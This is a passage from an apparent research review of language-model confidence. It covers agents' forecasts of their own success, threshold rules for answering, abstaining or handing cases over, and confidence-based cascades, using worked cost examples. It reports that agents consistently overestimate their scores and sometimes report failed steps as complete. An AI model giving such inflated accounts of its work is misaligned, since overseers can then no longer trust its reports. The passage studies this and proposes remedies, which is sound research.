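Such a correction would not fix forecasts for individual tasks. On a task that involved a web connection with access tokens, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both forecast 88%. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in none.

On TBLite, all three models' unadjusted forecasts had worse Brier scores than a single accurate global estimate would have had if used for every task. GLM-5.2 scored 0.21, but would have scored 0.20 by forecasting its own average success rate of 73% each time. The small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40, and the same method would have given each of them about 0.25.

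GLM-5.2 was the only frontier model in the study, so the comparison does not show how overconfidence changes with size. Tmax-9B was also 16 points less overconfident on TBLite than Qwen3.5-9B, the model it was trained from, although the two are the same size.

### Models from the second half of 2026

The finding that agents expect too much of their work still holds for newer models. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, engineering tasks that allow 4 to 18 hours of work. Agents could test their solutions on example cases but were scored on hidden ones. A score of 0 matches the solution the agent starts with, and 100 is an estimate of what current technology can achieve.

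After each run, the same model read the log of the work and forecast the hidden score. All 14 models forecast too high on average, by 13 to 40 points, with a mean of 21. They also gave a range meant to contain the score 80% of the time. The range contained the score in 55% of runs, and in nearly all the others the score was below the range.

The agents expected to score 5.5 points lower on the hidden cases than on the examples, but they scored about 18 points lower, so misread test results alone do not explain their inflated forecasts. In about half of the runs, the agents mentioned a risk that the solution would not work beyond the examples, yet their forecasts were just as inflated as in the other runs. When Cole and colleagues gave agents an extra hour on two of the tasks, those told to validate every change scored no better than those not told to.

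The same forecasts were useful for choosing among attempts. Each model made eight attempts at every task. Picking the attempt with the highest forecast achieved 41% of the improvement possible from picking the best attempt in hindsight, while picking by the score on the example cases achieved 50%. Subtracting 21 points from every forecast would not change these choices. It would also be too small a correction on some tasks, such as recognizing faults in unfamiliar machines, where the forecasts were about 50 points or more too high.

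Results from the newest models give some reason to revise Barkan and colleagues' finding that more capable models are no better at judging their own work. Zeng and colleagues examined the final reports that agents wrote after each step. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 43% of its steps overall, but only 26% of those it reported as complete without mentioning any gap. For Grok 4.7, the weakest model in the study, the figures were 86% and 82%, so a report of completion barely lowered the chance that it had failed. Across all nine models, agents reported completion without a gap in 73% of the steps they passed and 52% of those they failed. Treating these reports as yes-or-no confidence judgments gives an AUROC of about 0.6.

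Training can also improve forecasts, although the evidence comes from an older and much smaller model. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to state, at every step, its probability of completing the task, and rewarded it more the closer this probability was to the final outcome. In a simulated household, calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, while AUROC over the first three steps rose by only 0.05 to 0.10.

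Hathidara then separated two skills that a single AUROC combines: predicting which tasks the agent will fail, and predicting which of several attempts at the same task will fail. Most of the gain was in the first skill, and it was already present at the first step, before the agent had seen the result of any action. Such forecasts can help decide which tasks to give an agent, but they help little in deciding when to stop a particular attempt.

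## Which signal should decide when to answer, abstain or hand over

A system needs a rule for when to answer, abstain, or hand a case to a person or a stronger model. The rule depends on the probability that the system's answer is right and on how good or bad each outcome would be. Item confidence and global estimates can both supply that probability, but they suit different decisions.

### The threshold rule

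Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs L, and handing a case over costs c. Assume for now that whoever takes over always gets it right. If the system's answer has a probability p of being right, then

expected cost of answering = (1 − p) × L
cost of handing over = c

Answering is cheaper when (1 − p) × L is less than c, which gives the rule

answer when p > 1 − c/L

If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 10 and handing over carries a penalty of 2, the system should answer only when the probability that its answer is correct is above 0.8. The same rule covers abstention if the penalty for handing over is replaced by the penalty for leaving a question unanswered.

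Chow derived this rule in 1957, according to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019). He examined the trade-off between errors and rejected cases in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). The rule only requires knowing which side of the threshold the probability falls on, according to *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), so with a threshold of 0.8 the decision is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96.

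A test can create the same incentive through its scoring. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, observe that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and taking away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

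p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero, the score for abstaining, exactly when p is above t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The preprint gives 2 points at 0.75, which doesn't match its own formula.) With costs of 10 and 2, a right answer saves 2 compared with handing over and a wrong one loses 8, so the matching penalty is 4 points.

A later article on the same proposal, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), gives 1 point for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting t from each score and dividing the result by 1 − t gives the version with penalties, so the best policy is the same in both.

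### The case for each signal

Item confidence is the natural input for the threshold rule, because the rule applies to one case at a time. The argument for using it has three premises:

1. Cases differ in how likely the system is to be right, and some fall on each side of the threshold.
2. Confidence is higher where the system is more likely to be right.
3. The level of confidence is correct, at least near the threshold.

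A global estimate may be less inflated than item confidences, as it usually is in people and was in some of Xu, Wen and colleagues' tests of language models. It also suits decisions about a whole workload, such as whether to use the system for a type of work at all. But it is a single number for the whole set of items, so it cannot be used to choose which cases to hand over.

### A thousand cases

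An invented example shows how the two signals can work together. A wrong answer loses 10 points and handing over loses 2, so the threshold for answering is 0.8. Of 1,000 cases, 700 are easy. The system gives each of these a confidence of 0.97 and gets 95% of them right. The other 300 are hard, and the system gives each a confidence of 0.85 but gets only half of them right. Its overall accuracy is 0.815 and its mean item confidence is 0.934.

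| Policy | Handed over | Wrong answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over everything | 1,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Use the raw item confidences | 0 | 185 | 1,850 |
| Apply the true overall accuracy, 0.815, to every case | 0 | 185 | 1,850 |
| Shift the item confidences to a mean of 0.815 | 300 | 35 | 950 |
| Shift the item confidences to a mean of 0.93 | 0 | 185 | 1,850 |

Both raw confidences are above 0.8, so the system answers every case. Overall accuracy is also above 0.8, which leads to the same decision. Neither signal alone improves on answering every case, even though the item confidences are informative (AUROC 0.81) and the global estimate is exact.

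The successful policy combines them by shifting the confidences on the log-odds scale. The odds of an answer being right are p/(1 − p), and the shift divides the odds of every answer by the same number. This preserves the order of the confidences and keeps them between 0 and 1. Here the number that brings the mean down to 0.815 is about 3.56:

- For the easy cases, the odds fall from 32.3 to 9.1 and the confidence from 0.97 to 0.90.
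- For the hard cases, the odds fall from 5.7 to 1.6 and the confidence from 0.85 to 0.61.

Neither new figure equals the true accuracy, but both are on the correct side of 0.8, so the system hands over the 300 hard cases and the total cost falls by almost half. The system uses the item confidences to rank the cases and the global figure to correct the overall level of those confidences.

The global estimate can be fairly inaccurate without changing any decision. With any value between about 0.69 and 0.91, the system would answer the easy cases and hand over the hard ones. An inflated estimate of 0.93 nearly equals mean item confidence, so the shift almost disappears, the hard cases keep a confidence of 0.84 and the system answers everything. A model's global estimate is therefore useful as a correction only if it is clearly closer to the truth than its mean item confidence.

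### Where the premises fail

Item confidence can't improve the decision if the system is equally likely to be right on every case. Suppose that chance were 81.5% for each of the 1,000 cases. Answering would cost 1.85 per case on average, compared with 2 for handing over. Any differences in confidence would be noise, and each case handed over because of them would add 0.15 to the expected cost.

Real differences between cases don't affect the decision if every case falls on the same side of the threshold. In the original example, a hand-over cost of 6 would lower the threshold to 0.4, and the system should answer both kinds of case. A hand-over cost of 0.4 would raise it to 0.96, and the system should hand over both. An accurate global estimate is enough in either situation.

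When AUROC is near 0.5, confidence does not show which answers are more likely to be correct, even if some are, so the best policy is to treat all cases alike and base the decision on overall accuracy. The university questions in Cash and colleagues' study were close to this situation. At a threshold of 0.7, Claude Sonnet's accurate forecast of 63% would have correctly led to handing over every question, while ChatGPT's inflated forecast of 76% would have wrongly led to answering them all.

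A high AUROC doesn't guarantee good decisions, because it covers the whole range of confidence, while the rule only needs to separate cases around the threshold. With a threshold of 80%, for example, the rule needs to separate answers that are 85% likely to be right from those that are 75% likely. A model might be unable to do this even if it can distinguish answers that are 99% likely to be right from those that are 50% likely.

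Even when a model's confidence ranks its answers well, the level of confidence is often wrong enough to cancel the benefit. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. The prompt stated the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. The models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose.

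Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold rule themselves to each model's stated confidence. For penalties of 10 or more, this raised every model's score, for example from −0.54 to −0.09 for GPT-5-mini. But all ten scores remained negative, while abstaining on every question would have scored zero. The stated confidences were too high, with calibration errors from 47 to 85 percentage points, so many wrong answers still passed the threshold.

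A different threshold can make up for a wrong overall level of confidence. In the 1,000-case example, any cut-off between 0.85 and 0.97 on the raw confidences would give the same decisions as the shift. But a single cut-off is not enough when the error varies between types of case. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. The hard-easy effect creates the same need for separate thresholds in language models, because one correction can be too small for hard tasks and too large for easy ones.

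### Stating the threshold in the prompt

The simplest way to use the rule is to tell the model the threshold and let it decide. The model must then have a usable confidence estimate, compare it with the threshold and act on the result. There is good evidence that models' confidence influences whether they abstain, but they respond unreliably to a stated threshold.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested GPT-4o on 1,000 four-option questions, first without and then with the option to abstain. It measured the model's confidence from token probabilities calibrated on 1,000 other questions. With the option to abstain, the model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. Under the threshold rule, that would be the right cut-off if a wrong answer were a little over four times as bad as abstaining.

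The researchers also showed that confidence causes the change in behavior. They identified patterns of internal activity in Gemma 3 27B that went with high and low confidence, and added them to the model's activity as it ran. The model abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest low-confidence pattern and 7.0% of the time with the strongest high-confidence one.

GPT-4o made poor use of its confidence when deciding which questions to answer. It abstained on 57% of them, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69%, compared with 64% when it had to answer everything. Its token probabilities distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90 on the calibration questions. At that AUROC, if confidence in right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, answering only the 43% of questions with the highest confidence would give an accuracy of over 90%.

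Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested Kalai and colleagues' rule on 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although abstention should have stayed the same or risen. The models were responding to the wording of the request rather than the threshold.

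Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. The somewhat larger Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 scored 0.46 and 0.31, but they too hardly changed how often they abstained when the threshold on their own answers rose.

Larger models respond more to thresholds. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more as the threshold rose. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, though, all four scored less than they would have by always abstaining. GPT-4o also responds to thresholds, but Moon notes that it abstained on 47% of four-option questions at a threshold of 10%, where even a blind guess is worth making.

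Applying the threshold in software outside the model is therefore safer. Moon tried this by asking each model whether its answer was correct, using checked answers to convert the probability of a "yes" into an expected accuracy, and comparing that with the threshold. The share of questions answered fell from 46% at a threshold of 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. At 0.5, the average gain over always abstaining was 0.092 points per question, compared with 0.025 when the models decided for themselves using the "I abstain" line. Perfect selection would have gained 0.237. At 0.75, the outside threshold had no clear advantage.

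### Matching the signal to the decision

The threshold rule decides single cases, but anyone who runs such a system also has to make decisions about the workload as a whole.

| Decision | Signal it needs |
|---|---|
| Whether to use the system for a type of work | Overall accuracy if it must answer everything; otherwise the cost of its best policy |
| How many reviewers to staff | The number of cases expected to fall below the threshold |
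| Where to set the threshold on stated confidence | The costs, and measured accuracy at each level of confidence near the threshold |
| Which cases to review with a fixed budget | The order of the item confidences |

Overall accuracy is enough to decide whether to deploy a system only if the system has to answer every case. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 cases are easy and 600 are hard, with the same accuracies as before. Overall accuracy is then 0.68, below the threshold of 0.8, so a manager who looked only at that figure would hand over every case, at a cost of 2,000. Having the system answer the 400 easy cases and hand over the rest would cost 1,400.

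Staffing depends on the number of cases below the threshold, which differs from the number of errors. In the original example, the system would make 185 errors if it answered everything, but it should hand over the 300 hard cases, half of which it would get right. Planning for 185 reviews would therefore leave too few reviewers. Planning from the raw confidences would leave none, since no case has a raw confidence below the threshold. If hard cases tend to arrive together, the busiest days will need more reviewers than an average day.

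When the review budget is fixed, the level of confidence doesn't matter, only how the cases rank. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* describes this setting as one where the cost of abstention can't be specified precisely, but people can process only a limited number of rejected cases. If reviewers have time for 100 of the 1,000 cases, they should take the 100 with the lowest confidence. The raw confidences correctly identify the hard cases, so a reviewer who is always right would prevent 50 errors this way, compared with about 18 if the 100 cases were chosen at random. Even an accurate global estimate cannot improve on random selection.

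An organization may instead set a maximum error rate for the answers it gives. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that the same kind of policy is best whether the aim is to minimize expected loss, to answer as many cases as possible within a target error rate, or to minimize errors while answering a set share of cases. The system answers cases below a risk threshold and rejects those above it, and it may have to choose at random among cases exactly at the threshold. A score that ranks cases correctly by risk is enough to build such a policy, but finding the threshold for a target error rate also requires knowing how often the answers given are wrong.

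Suppose at most 10% of the system's answers may be wrong. Answering only the 700 easy cases gives an error rate of 5%, so the system can also answer some hard ones. It can add 87, chosen at random because the hard cases all have the same confidence, for an expected 78.5 errors in 787 answers.

### Measured accuracy and work without labels

When someone has checked a representative sample of a model's answers, the measured accuracy should replace the model's own global estimate. The sample can be small, as Cho and colleagues showed with 16 checked answers. In the 1,000-case example, checking 64 answers would give an accuracy estimate inside the usable range, 0.69 to 0.91, about 98% of the time. At 2 per case, the checks would cost 128 once, while the better policy saves 900 on every 1,000 cases.

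The sample has to include confident answers. In the example, a company that checked only the cases it hands over would measure 50% accuracy, because all of them are hard. That figure would be correct for those cases but far too low for the whole workload.

With enough checked answers, a researcher can measure accuracy at each level of confidence and no longer needs the global figure. Twenty answers with a stated confidence of 0.85 would be enough to reveal the problem in the example, since the chance of 16 or more being right is less than 1% if accuracy is 50%. Real confidences take many values, so a full correction needs more data. For one of Moon's models at a threshold of 0.75, a correction based on 100 checked answers gave a score slightly below that of always abstaining. Using 200 answers gave a score slightly above it, and using 2,540 improved the score only a little more.

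Sometimes no labels exist, because the work is new, the outcome won't be known for years or nobody can judge the answers. The model's global estimate can then serve as a provisional figure for its accuracy, preferably after subtracting the overconfidence the model showed on similar work. If the global estimate differs from mean item confidence, the lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate, since some of the models that Xu, Wen and colleagues tested underestimated their total scores on easy questions.

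When a mistake would be expensive, handing over every case at first limits the possible loss. In the example, this costs 2,000 regardless of the system's accuracy, while answering every case would cost 5,000 if accuracy were 50%. Handing over also produces labels, provided the system records its own answer to each case before a person takes over.

### When the mix of cases changes

Overall accuracy changes with the mix of easy and hard cases, even if the system stays the same. If the mix shifts from 700 easy and 300 hard cases to 400 easy and 600 hard, accuracy falls from 0.815 to 0.68. Someone who still applied 0.815 to every case would answer them all, for a total penalty of 3,200.

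Corrected item confidences work better after this change. If answers at 0.97 are still right 95% of the time and those at 0.85 still half the time, the same cut-off hands over the 600 hard cases and the cost is 1,400. The new overall accuracy can also be calculated without further checking: 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.68.

This calculation fails if a stated confidence no longer corresponds to the same accuracy. Moon fitted the correction on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, and applied it to PopQA, another such set. At 0.75, the outside threshold let through 29% of the answers and scored worse than always abstaining. A correction fitted on PopQA was too cautious on TriviaQA. Such a change may not be visible in the confidences unless the answers are labeled as right or wrong, so someone has to keep checking a random sample of answers.

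Statisticians can also estimate a new mix without labels, under a different assumption. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes a method that Saerens and colleagues proposed in 2002 for estimating how common each class has become. It starts from the old class frequencies, adjusts the classifier's probabilities to fit them, averages the adjusted probabilities to get new frequencies, and repeats. The method assumes that only the class frequencies have changed, and that cases within each class look the same as before. This might hold for a classifier of chest scans during an outbreak, when more patients have the disease but it looks no different on a scan.

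The assumption usually fails if the two classes are "right answer" and "wrong answer". In the original mix, 82% of the right answers and 19% of the wrong ones had a confidence of 0.97. In the new mix, 40% of all answers have that confidence. If the 82% and 19% still held, overall accuracy would be 34%, because 0.34 × 82% + 0.66 × 19% is about 40%, but the true accuracy is 68%.

The method also needs a fully calibrated and reasonably accurate classifier, according to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026). The 2019 article found that temperature scaling, a common correction that makes all probabilities more or less extreme, left a systematic bias in the average predictions. The method therefore still requires labeled cases from the old mix, even though it estimates the new mix without labels.

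### Handing over to someone who can also be wrong

The threshold rule so far assumes that whoever takes over is always right. If a person has a probability h of being right on the case, handing over costs c + (1 − h) × L, and the rule becomes

answer when p > h − c/L

With L = 10 and c = 2, the threshold is 0.8, as before, if the person is always right. It falls to 0.7 if they are right 90% of the time and to 0.4 if they are right 60% of the time. In the last case the system should answer even the hard cases, because handing over adds 2 to the loss and the person would do only slightly better. The relevant h is the person's accuracy on the cases they would receive, which may be much lower than their usual accuracy if those cases are hard for everyone.

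Computer scientists study this problem as learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues introduced. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that if only errors matter, the best policy is to hand a case over when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. The framework also allows an additional penalty for each consultation. If handing over carries the same penalty in every case, whatever the expert decides, the best policy reduces to Chow's rule.

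This comparison requires information about the person as well as the model's confidence. Suppose that the 300 hard cases in the example are of two kinds. The system gets half of each kind right, but a person gets 95% of the first 150 right and only 55% of the other 150. Handing over costs 2.5 per case for the first kind and 6.5 for the second, while answering costs 5 for both. The best policy is to hand over only the first kind, which costs 1,475 in total, compared with 1,700 for handing over all 300. Even a perfectly calibrated model would give all of these cases a confidence of 0.5, so its confidence could not distinguish the two kinds.

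Mozannar and Sontag get that information from records of the expert's past decisions. They add "defer" to the labels the model can choose. During training, the correct label always counts as right, and "defer" also counts as right if the expert got that case right. The model defers when "defer" has the highest score. With enough data and a flexible enough model, that score comes to reflect the expert's chance of being right.

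A simpler method estimates the model's and the expert's chances of being right separately and compares them. Mozannar and Sontag point out that this works if both estimates are correct, but can waste a limited model's capacity. In their example, the expert is always right on the larger of two groups of cases, and a simple model could learn the smaller group but not both. A model trained without regard to the expert tries to fit all the cases and does badly on both groups. A model trained together with the deferral rule can concentrate on the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

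People who use a finished language model and cannot retrain it don't get this advantage of joint training. They can still learn the deferral rule separately, using records of which cases the model and the human expert each got right. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) reviews and extends later work on systems with several experts, where the loss from deferring to each expert varies from case to case. The system answers or defers to one of the experts, whichever has the lowest expected loss.

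## What happens when item confidence is used to hand work on

Most studies that use item confidence to decide which cases to hand over test it in a cascade, where a cheap model attempts every case and a stronger model takes over when the cheap model's confidence falls below a threshold. Handing cases to a stronger model usually raises accuracy however they are picked, so the fair comparison is between picking cases by confidence and picking the same number at random. Confidence beats random selection on most tasks but does no better on some. Few studies compare it with a rule based on average accuracy for each type of task.

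### Scoring students' explanations

*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* tested three cascades on conversations in which high-school students explained their mathematics to a chatbot. The models made 2,100 decisions about whether a student had met a scoring criterion. A decision counted as correct if it matched the majority view of three expert raters. Each small model gave its decision and a confidence score from 0 to 100 in one reply.

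The researcher measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and looked for the cheapest threshold that kept kappa within 0.02 of the large model's. No threshold did this for Gemini, so its column shows the best available one.

| Result | Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 nano to GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
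| AUROC of the small model's confidence | 0.857 | 0.757 | 0.678 |
| Threshold | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Decisions escalated (%) | 7 | 47 | 13 |
| Kappa, small model alone | 0.783 | 0.677 | 0.740 |
| Kappa on the decisions it kept | 0.831 | 0.869 | 0.828 |
| Kappa, cascade | 0.802 | 0.763 | 0.783 |
| Kappa, large model alone | 0.819 | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| Cost saved compared with the large model (%) | 76 | 49 | 81 |
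| Median time saved (%) | 61 | 64 | 82 |

The researcher concludes that confidence was good enough in Haiku and nano but not in Flash-Lite, because only the Gemini cascade was detectably worse than its large model. Flash-Lite used only three confidence values, all close to 100. Even the highest threshold tested escalated only 13% of its decisions, so a user could not gain accuracy by escalating a few more.

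This verdict overstates the difference between Claude and Gemini. The Claude cascade fell 0.017 short of its large model and the Gemini cascade 0.026, but the 95% confidence interval for Claude includes losses of up to 0.039. The Gemini cascade, with Flash-Lite as its small model, closed 61% of the gap in kappa between its small and large models, while the Claude cascade, with Haiku, closed 53%. The Claude cascade came closer to its large model partly because Haiku was already nearly as good as Opus.

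Nano escalated almost half of its decisions. Compared with Haiku, it was further behind its large model, and its confidence separated right decisions from wrong ones less well. These are more likely reasons than underconfidence, which is the researcher's explanation, because the procedure picked each threshold by its results, and that makes up for confidence that is too low overall.

Many of the escalated decisions were hard for the large models too. On the 139 that Haiku escalated, Opus reached a kappa of only 0.47, compared with 0.21 for Haiku. Haiku's AUROC was 0.876 where the experts agreed unanimously and 0.620 where they split two to one, so some of these cases may have had no clear right answer.

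These results come from a simulation on four mathematics problems, in which both models scored everything and the researcher applied the thresholds afterwards. Choosing the threshold on one part of the data and testing it on the rest gave almost the same kappas.

### Risk–coverage curves

A risk–coverage curve shows, for every possible threshold, the share of cases that a system answers itself (coverage) and the share of those answers that are wrong (risk). *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the modern version of this trade-off to work by El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010.

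Suppose a model gives ten answers, and the fifth, eighth and tenth most confident are wrong. If it keeps only the four most confident answers, coverage is 40% and risk is zero. If it keeps the top eight, coverage is 80% and risk is 25%. If it keeps all ten, risk is 30%, which is also the average risk at any coverage if it picks answers at random.

The curve depends only on the order of the answers, not on the level of confidence. Suppose the first model's ten confidences are 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.84, 0.78, 0.74, 0.70, 0.64, 0.55 and 0.40. A second model gives the same answers, but each of its confidences is halfway between the first model's figure and 1. The two curves are identical, but at a threshold of 0.8 the first model keeps four answers, all correct, and the second keeps eight, two of them wrong.

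*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives a formula that brings the threshold t back in. If a right answer earns 1 − t points, a wrong one loses t and abstaining scores zero, the average score per question is

utility = coverage × (1 − risk − t)

At t = 0.8, the first model scores 0.4 × (1 − 0 − 0.8) = 0.08. The second scores 0.8 × (1 − 0.25 − 0.8) = −0.04, which is worse than answering nothing.

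The curve also shows little about how much work reviewers will receive. The first model hands over six cases in ten and the second two in ten, but you can't predict either figure from the curve without first setting the threshold. Handed-over cases also tend to take longer. In the study of mathematics scoring, the experts spent more time on decisions where Haiku was less confident (rank correlation −0.43), so reviewing the 7% of decisions handed over would take a person more than 7% of the time needed to review them all.

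The trade-off between error rate and coverage can differ greatly between confidence signals, even for one model on one test. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had Qwen-7B check its own answers to ARC-Challenge science questions. At 80% coverage, the error rate was 27.1% with this self-check and 36.9% with the average token log-probability. With errors limited to 10%, the model could answer 46.3% of the questions using the self-check, but only 0.9% using the average. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the self-check did slightly worse than the total log-probability of the answer, with error rates of 39.5% and 37.5% at 80% coverage.

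### Token probabilities in medicine

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on about 2,500 questions from the US medical licensing exam. In every model, the probability of the chosen letter predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. Its AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.87, compared with 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence.

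GPT-4o got 89% of its answers right overall. The best threshold on stated confidence kept about 62% of the answers, and 95% of those were right. The best threshold on token probability kept about 72%, and 98% of those were right, so token probability left fewer cases to hand over and fewer errors among the answers kept. GPT-3.5's stated confidence was nearly useless. Its best threshold kept about 93% of the answers and raised accuracy only from 60% to 61%.

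The researchers ran the tests in 2024 and chose each threshold on the same questions they used to test it, which inflates the results for both signals. Token probabilities are also often unavailable. According to *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, Anthropic's interface doesn't provide them, and OpenAI's doesn't provide them for reasoning models.

A system with access to a model's internals can decide whether to hand a problem on before the model answers, which avoids wasting compute on a failed attempt. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a simple classifier used the internal activity of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to estimate how likely the model was to solve a mathematics problem. Sending the problem to the larger GPT-OSS-20B whenever the estimate was below 0.6 matched GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy of 91.2% and cost 17% less.

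### Nearly constant confidence in essay marking

Some models give almost the same confidence to every item, so a threshold can't usefully separate the items to hand on from the rest. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had three models mark psychology assignments from three British universities and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. They examined more than 4,000 ratings per model, from 153 assignments marked under 27 versions of the prompt.

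| Model | Mean confidence | Standard deviation | Share of the most common value (%) | Correlation with size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.1 | 5.4 | 56 | −0.001 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.9 | 3.0 | 47 | 0.049 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.5 | 3.1 | 39 | 0.113 |

An informative confidence rating would correlate negatively with the size of the error. Claude's correlation was zero, and Gemini and GPT made slightly larger errors when more confident. The researchers dropped the ratings from their analysis. At a confidence threshold of 70, Gemini would have kept every assignment and Claude would have handed over nearly all of them, although their average errors were almost the same (7.2 and 7.4 marks).

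Knowing which university an assignment came from was more useful than knowing the models' confidence. The best method scored 0.616 at Cambridge but only 0.345 at Manchester Metropolitan on a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily. A sample of human marks from each university would therefore be a better guide to where to use these models than their confidence.

The mathematics study may have been more successful because each decision was either right or wrong. A mark of 64 is neither right nor wrong when the human marker gave 66, so it is less clear what a level of confidence in that mark refers to.

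### Small changes in wording

Even an informative confidence score can be too unstable for a fixed threshold. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) took 99 trivia answers from each of two models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. For the same answers, they asked for the probability that the answer was true, asked a paraphrase of that question, and asked for the probability that the answer was wrong, which they subtracted from one.

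Compared with the first wording, the other two moved 4.0% to 9.1% of the answers across a threshold of 0.8, or four to nine answers, in sets where DeepSeek had made nine errors and Sonnet eight. Rewording also changed how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, with Sonnet's AUROC falling from 0.959 to 0.927 and 0.909. Part of Sonnet's change may be ordinary variation between runs, because it ran with some randomness and the researchers didn't repeat the original question. A threshold tuned with one wording still needs to be rechecked whenever someone edits the prompt.

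Asking the model the same question again is not a safe substitute. The researchers collected three more answers to each question. All three repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. A rule that hands a question on only when the answers disagree would have missed those six errors.

If a model decides when to abstain, its confidence cut-off determines how much work it hands on. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found that, with no threshold in the prompt, Gemma 3 27B abstained when its confidence was below about 39%. When the prompt stated a threshold, Gemma gave its confidence too little weight, so a one-point rise in confidence offset only a 0.66-point rise in the threshold. Moon describes earlier work in which frontier models made better choices when researchers split the task into answering, estimating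 confidence and calculating expected value.

Abstention benchmarks don't always test whether models can recognize answerable questions that they would get wrong, which a cascade requires. AbstentionBench, which Moon also describes, instead measures whether models decline questions that have no answer.

### Misleading additions to a question

Changing the question can do more damage than changing the request for confidence. In *Wrong and More Confident*, 38 models answered 60 graduate economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage. In a separate call, they rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. The passage lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on the problems a model had rated easiest, from 66.6% to 49.0%, and by 6.1 points on those it had rated hardest.

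If a system handed over the group of problems that the models rated hardest, 17% of the cases, its accuracy on the rest would be about 65% for the original problems and 51% for those altered to include the passage, based on the published figures. The system would have no reason to hand over more of the altered problems, because the models rated them slightly easier, if anything.

Part of the difference between easy and hard problems arises because accuracy could not fall where it was already zero. In the hardest-rated group, 42% of model-problem pairs had no right answers even without the passage. The ratings were also of difficulty, which may behave differently from confidence in an answer already given.

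### Errors that the next model can correct

Low confidence has to pick out errors that the next model would correct, not just any errors. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested this with three pairs of small open models on questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. They measured confidence as the difference in probability between the top two options. The table shows the range over the three pairs when the larger model took half the questions.

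| Task | Small model right (%) | Larger model right (%) | Gain over random selection (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | 37 to 49 | 63 to 74 | 1.4 to 4.7 |
| Topic classification (SIB-200) | 54 to 75 | 83 to 86 | 2.5 to 5.6 |
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-ProX-Lite) | 15 to 21 | 24 to 29 | 1.1 for one pair, no reliable gain for two |

On the last task, perfect selection would have raised accuracy to between 33% and 36%, but selection by confidence reached only 20% to 25%. The small models made plenty of errors that the larger model could have corrected, but they were often highly confident in them.

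Ranking questions from all four languages together also made the share of escalated questions differ between languages by up to 30 percentage points. Escalating the least confident half within each language removed this disparity with little loss of accuracy. The differences in confidence between languages therefore seem to have carried little useful information.

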